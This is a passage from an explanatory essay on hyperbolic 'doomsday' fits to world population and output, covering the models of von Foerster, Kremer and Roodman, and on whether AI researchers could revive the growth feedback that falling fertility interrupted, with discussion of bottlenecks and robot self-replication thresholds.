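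- Hold out the most recent data. World population was 1 billion in 1805 and 2 billion in 1926. A simple hyperbola through those two points reaches infinity in 2047 and gives 3.3 billion people for 1974, when there were 4 billion. A hyperbola through the points for 1926 and 1974 reaches infinity in 2022 and gives 8.7 billion for 2000, when there were about 6.2 billion. If the date moves by 25 years when one point changes, a margin of five years is too narrow. A date that keeps moving later as new data arrive is a sign that growth is already slowing.

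- Fit the growth rate as well as the total, and look closely at the last decade or two. World population was still above the 1960 formula in 1987, more than ten years after its growth rate had dropped below the formula's.

- Vary the exponent. For world population, a modest increase in k can move the singularity by decades with little effect on the fit before 1960. A forecast that fixes k at 1 should give a reason for doing so. Otherwise it should report the whole range of dates that fit about equally well.

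- Name the mechanism and what would stop it. The feedback between population and technology requires people to turn better technology into more surviving children. By 1963 there was strong evidence that this link could break. The United Nations reported that women in developed countries had an average of 1.4 daughters, compared with 2.9 in developing countries. Fertility separated the two groups of countries more sharply than income, literacy or the share of people living in cities.

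## Could AI restart the feedback that slower population growth interrupted?

If growth once accelerated because larger populations had more inventors, machines that can invent might make it accelerate again. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) and credited most of the good ideas in it to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

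For most of history, extra output fed extra people, and some of those people had ideas that raised output further. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Industrial machines made up for some of the missing labour but not for the missing inventors, because "tractors can't invent things". AI might do the work of those inventors. If it did, money would buy more AI systems, which would do more research, which would bring in more money.

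Alexander attributes the loop between people and technology to von Foerster, although the 1960 article argued from coalitions and later authors supplied the loop. He also has population leaving the curve in 1961, about three decades too early. Neither mistake affects his main argument, which has four premises:

- Feedback between people and ideas drove the past acceleration.
- Falling fertility stopped it.
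- AI systems can do the work of researchers.
- Nothing else becomes scarce enough to hold growth back.

### Does feedback explain the growth of world output?

World output offers a test of the feedback, in addition to Kremer's isolated regions. David Roodman, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), modelled it in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) and explained the results for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In simplified form, his model is:

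growth rate of output = s Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, and s, B and δ are constants. When B is positive, a larger economy tends to grow faster. The random shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars, and their effects last because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. In one of Roodman's simulated histories the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not taken off by 5000 CE.

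Roodman fitted the model to estimates of output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He found a B of 0.55, which means that doubling output raises its growth rate by 46%. He had hoped that the random term would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. In the fitted model, however, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69, assuming the equation itself is right.

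To test the model's predictions, Roodman refitted it for each date using only earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, so growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier history. This counts against a claim in Alexander's essay, which he credits to Christiano, that the Industrial Revolution continued the old trend but with growth raising incomes instead of population. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicted. The technical paper dates the start of the shortfall to 1960.

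The predicted date also moves as data accumulate. Roodman got 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019. Johansen and Sornette's population date had moved later in much the same way. When Roodman fitted the model to population alone, the median date was 2175.

Roodman also drew a simple curve without random shocks, in which world output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, measured in 1990 dollars. For 2026, the curve gives about $133 trillion and a growth rate above 8%. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year since 2019, which puts it near $90 trillion, about a third below the curve.

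Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, restated the forecast as a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. This version is more useful than a date for infinite output because it could turn out to be true. Standard extrapolations put growth at about 3% or less. Output doubles in 23 years at 3% growth and in less than three years at 30%.

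### Did falling fertility stop the acceleration?

The table gives average yearly growth rates calculated from Roodman's data.

| Period | World output | Population | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.46% | 0.07% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 0.41% | 0.43% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.09% | 0.79% | 1.30% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.77% | 0.93% | 0.84% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.79% | 1.91% | 2.88% |
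| 1973–2000 | 3.08% | 1.62% | 1.46% |

Output growth fell by 1.7 percentage points after 1973. Slower population growth directly accounts for only 0.3 points of that, and slower growth in output per person accounts for the rest. Fertility fell too late to have caused the slowdown in output per person by reducing the number of people producing ideas. World fertility began its long fall in the mid-1960s, and fewer births in 1970 would not have reduced the number of researchers until the 1990s.

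Alexander's partial answer is that most inventions come from a few rich countries where population growth slowed earlier. But he acknowledges that a rising share of people became researchers, so the supply of inventors did not stop growing when births fell. The United States is a difficult case for his argument. According to Roodman, its population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person grew by a fairly steady 1.7% a year. This suggests that the link between births and invention is loose, though it does not refute the premise, because a country can use ideas from elsewhere.

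It is also unclear whether there was a sharp break around 1960. The years from 1950 to 1973 included recovery from a world war and rapid catch-up by poorer countries. Averaging them with the war years before them gives output growth of 2.9% a year from 1913 to 1973, compared with 3.3% from 1973 to 2019. Growth was still speeding up slightly, though far less than a B of 0.55 requires.

A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a related objection to Alexander's graph, which plots the economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020. Counting back from 2050 or 2100 instead brings the latest points close to a straight line, and the break nearly disappears. Someone replied by pointing to Christiano's version, which plots doubling time against the size of the economy, so it does not depend on a chosen year. It still shows the slowdown.

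Once fertility declined, higher output no longer automatically led to a larger population, but it is much less certain that this caused the slowdown of the 1970s. If the slowdown happened because ideas had become harder to find, adding researchers would help less than Alexander's argument suggests.

### Can AI systems replace researchers?

When Alexander wrote in 2019, this premise was speculation. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of the laboratories' research. In 2026, they also proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Organizations in these fields already buy research without hiring more people.

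AI can probably substitute for human researchers most easily where a computer can check the results, as with mathematical proofs or programs that have tests. No such check exists for whether a research question is worth five years of work.

Even AI that could perfectly substitute for human researchers would not guarantee accelerating growth. Whether growth accelerates depends on φ, the exponent in Kremer's technology equation that sets how existing technology affects further invention. If AI does all the research, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to output, and output rises in proportion to technology, then the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^φ, where A is the level of technology. Growth therefore accelerates only if φ is above zero, whereas with the old feedback through population it could accelerate even with a φ of almost −2.

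If φ is 0.4, as Kremer estimated, and technology starts out growing by 2% a year, it first doubles after 30 years and reaches the singularity after 125. If AI also multiplied the number of researchers by ten at the outset, growth would start at 20% a year and the singularity would come after 12.5 years. A rapid explosion therefore requires a sudden jump in the amount of research as well as restored feedback.

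Kremer's φ is probably too high for this purpose, because he assumed that the number of inventors grew only as fast as population. If the number of researchers grew by 4% a year while technology grew by 2%, φ would be −1. For growth to accelerate, the number of AI researchers would then have to more than quadruple each time technology doubled, but growth in output would only double their number. The rest of the increase would have to come from cheaper computing and more efficient AI.

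AI could restart this feedback, which is the best reason to expect it to behave differently from earlier machines. AI research can make AI researchers cheaper and better, whereas farming research fed more people without making them quicker at inventing things. Roodman says ideas may have become harder to find over the last 50 years, but his fit shows no clear trend over the longer period.

### What else could hold growth back?

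Alexander expected growth to run into some other bottleneck eventually, but thought things could get "very strange" first. A bottleneck can matter early. For example, if a research project takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments, an AI that thinks ten times as fast shortens it from twelve months to about six and a half. An infinitely fast AI would still need six months. Finishing sooner would require running the experiments faster or doing without them.

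Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI capabilities. Hospitals, courts and firms have to change how they work before they can benefit from a new capability. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They count both as transformative, but neither made world output grow by 30% a year.

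Many heads of AI companies instead predict that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. Their strongest point is that AI research takes place in a few laboratories that can change their methods quickly, so slow change elsewhere, such as in hospitals, does not prevent them from training better models. Kapoor and colleagues do not rule this out. They think the question of whether AI could improve itself needs evidence, and have founded a research organisation to study it and the bottlenecks.

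Both views could be partly right, with AI improving very quickly while the wider economy responds slowly. But Alexander's loop depends on economic growth to fund the next round of AI researchers. Investors can provide the money in advance for a time, but they will expect returns. So far, the growth of world output shows no sign of the loop restarting.

Natural resources are another possible limit. When Roodman added resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He hoped this was unrealistic, because the model does not let people change their behaviour as resources run out. He still regarded AI as the most plausible route to another economic explosion, and took the predictions of infinity as a sign that growth is unstable and could accelerate or collapse.

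### Robots that build robots

Zaccone, one of the physicists who recently revisited the doomsday scenario, has also applied a population equation to machines. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, start from this equation:

dN/dt = r N e^(KN)

Here r and K are constants. If K is negative, the growth rate falls as the population grows. If K is positive, the growth rate rises with the population, which reaches infinity on a finite date, as in the 1960 formula. For humans, they fitted a negative K to the UN projections for 2025 to 2050, when the growth rate falls from 0.88% to 0.49%.

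The forecast for humanoid robots uses a modified equation, because people build robots in factories and robots do not reproduce. The equation is set to give 10,000 robots in 2025 and a billion in 2050. The 2050 figure is a projection by the bank Morgan Stanley, so the curve is a scenario and not a fit to observations. Extended to 2100, it gives about 4 billion robots, compared with the UN's projection of 10.2 billion people.

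Robots would match the number of people by 2100 only with a much stronger source of growth, such as robots that help to build other robots. Zaccone and colleagues calculated that such production would sustain itself only if each robot helped to build more than one other, on average, before it wore out. This threshold is similar to replacement fertility. For robots that last ten years, it is ten new robots a year for every hundred in use. To match the number of people by 2100, every hundred robots would have to build about 13 a year from 2050 onwards, assuming that their productivity did not change as their numbers grew.

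Zaccone and colleagues include parity by 2050 as a deliberately extreme test, not a forecast. It would require the number of robots to grow by 73.5% a year for 25 years. No data yet exist on how much robots contribute to building robots.

The threshold is useful, but it does not test Alexander's argument, because it counts robots but not software. A billion shelf-stacking robots would be like his tractors, while a data centre full of AI systems doing research might contain no robots.

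Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues propose human population since the Industrial Revolution as a model for the growth of AI, and conclude that general constraints will keep both from reaching a singularity. Their conclusion about AI doesn't follow, because they fit no data on AI, and population stopped following its earlier growth curve largely because couples chose to have fewer children, which has no obvious equivalent in AI.

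### The coincidence of dates

Six days before the predicted doomsday, the Dutch AI news site WATTBA published an article about the 1960 calculation and said in its headline that the date was now about AI. AI did advance very quickly in 2026, but the 1960 equation was a forecast of population, and progress in AI does not make that forecast more accurate. The equation gave 205 billion people for the start of 2026, about 25 times the actual number.

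Alexander's argument also doesn't support the 2026 date. If the feedback stopped decades ago, growth fell behind the curve, and a restart would have to begin from a smaller population and a lower growth rate than the curve predicted for today. The new curve would have its own singularity date, so anyone who thinks AI is restarting the feedback has to give up the original forecast.

An important year for AI was also likely to fall near some published singularity date. Hyperbolas fitted to population or output have given 2005, 2014, 2026, 2031, 2040, 2047 and 2056, among other years, and almost any year in the first half of this century is within about five years of one of them.

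The case for an AI singularity has never depended on the population curve. The philosopher Thorstad, a critic of the idea, traces its defenders from the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s to the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one. Whether that is true depends on what AI systems can do, so population data cannot settle it.
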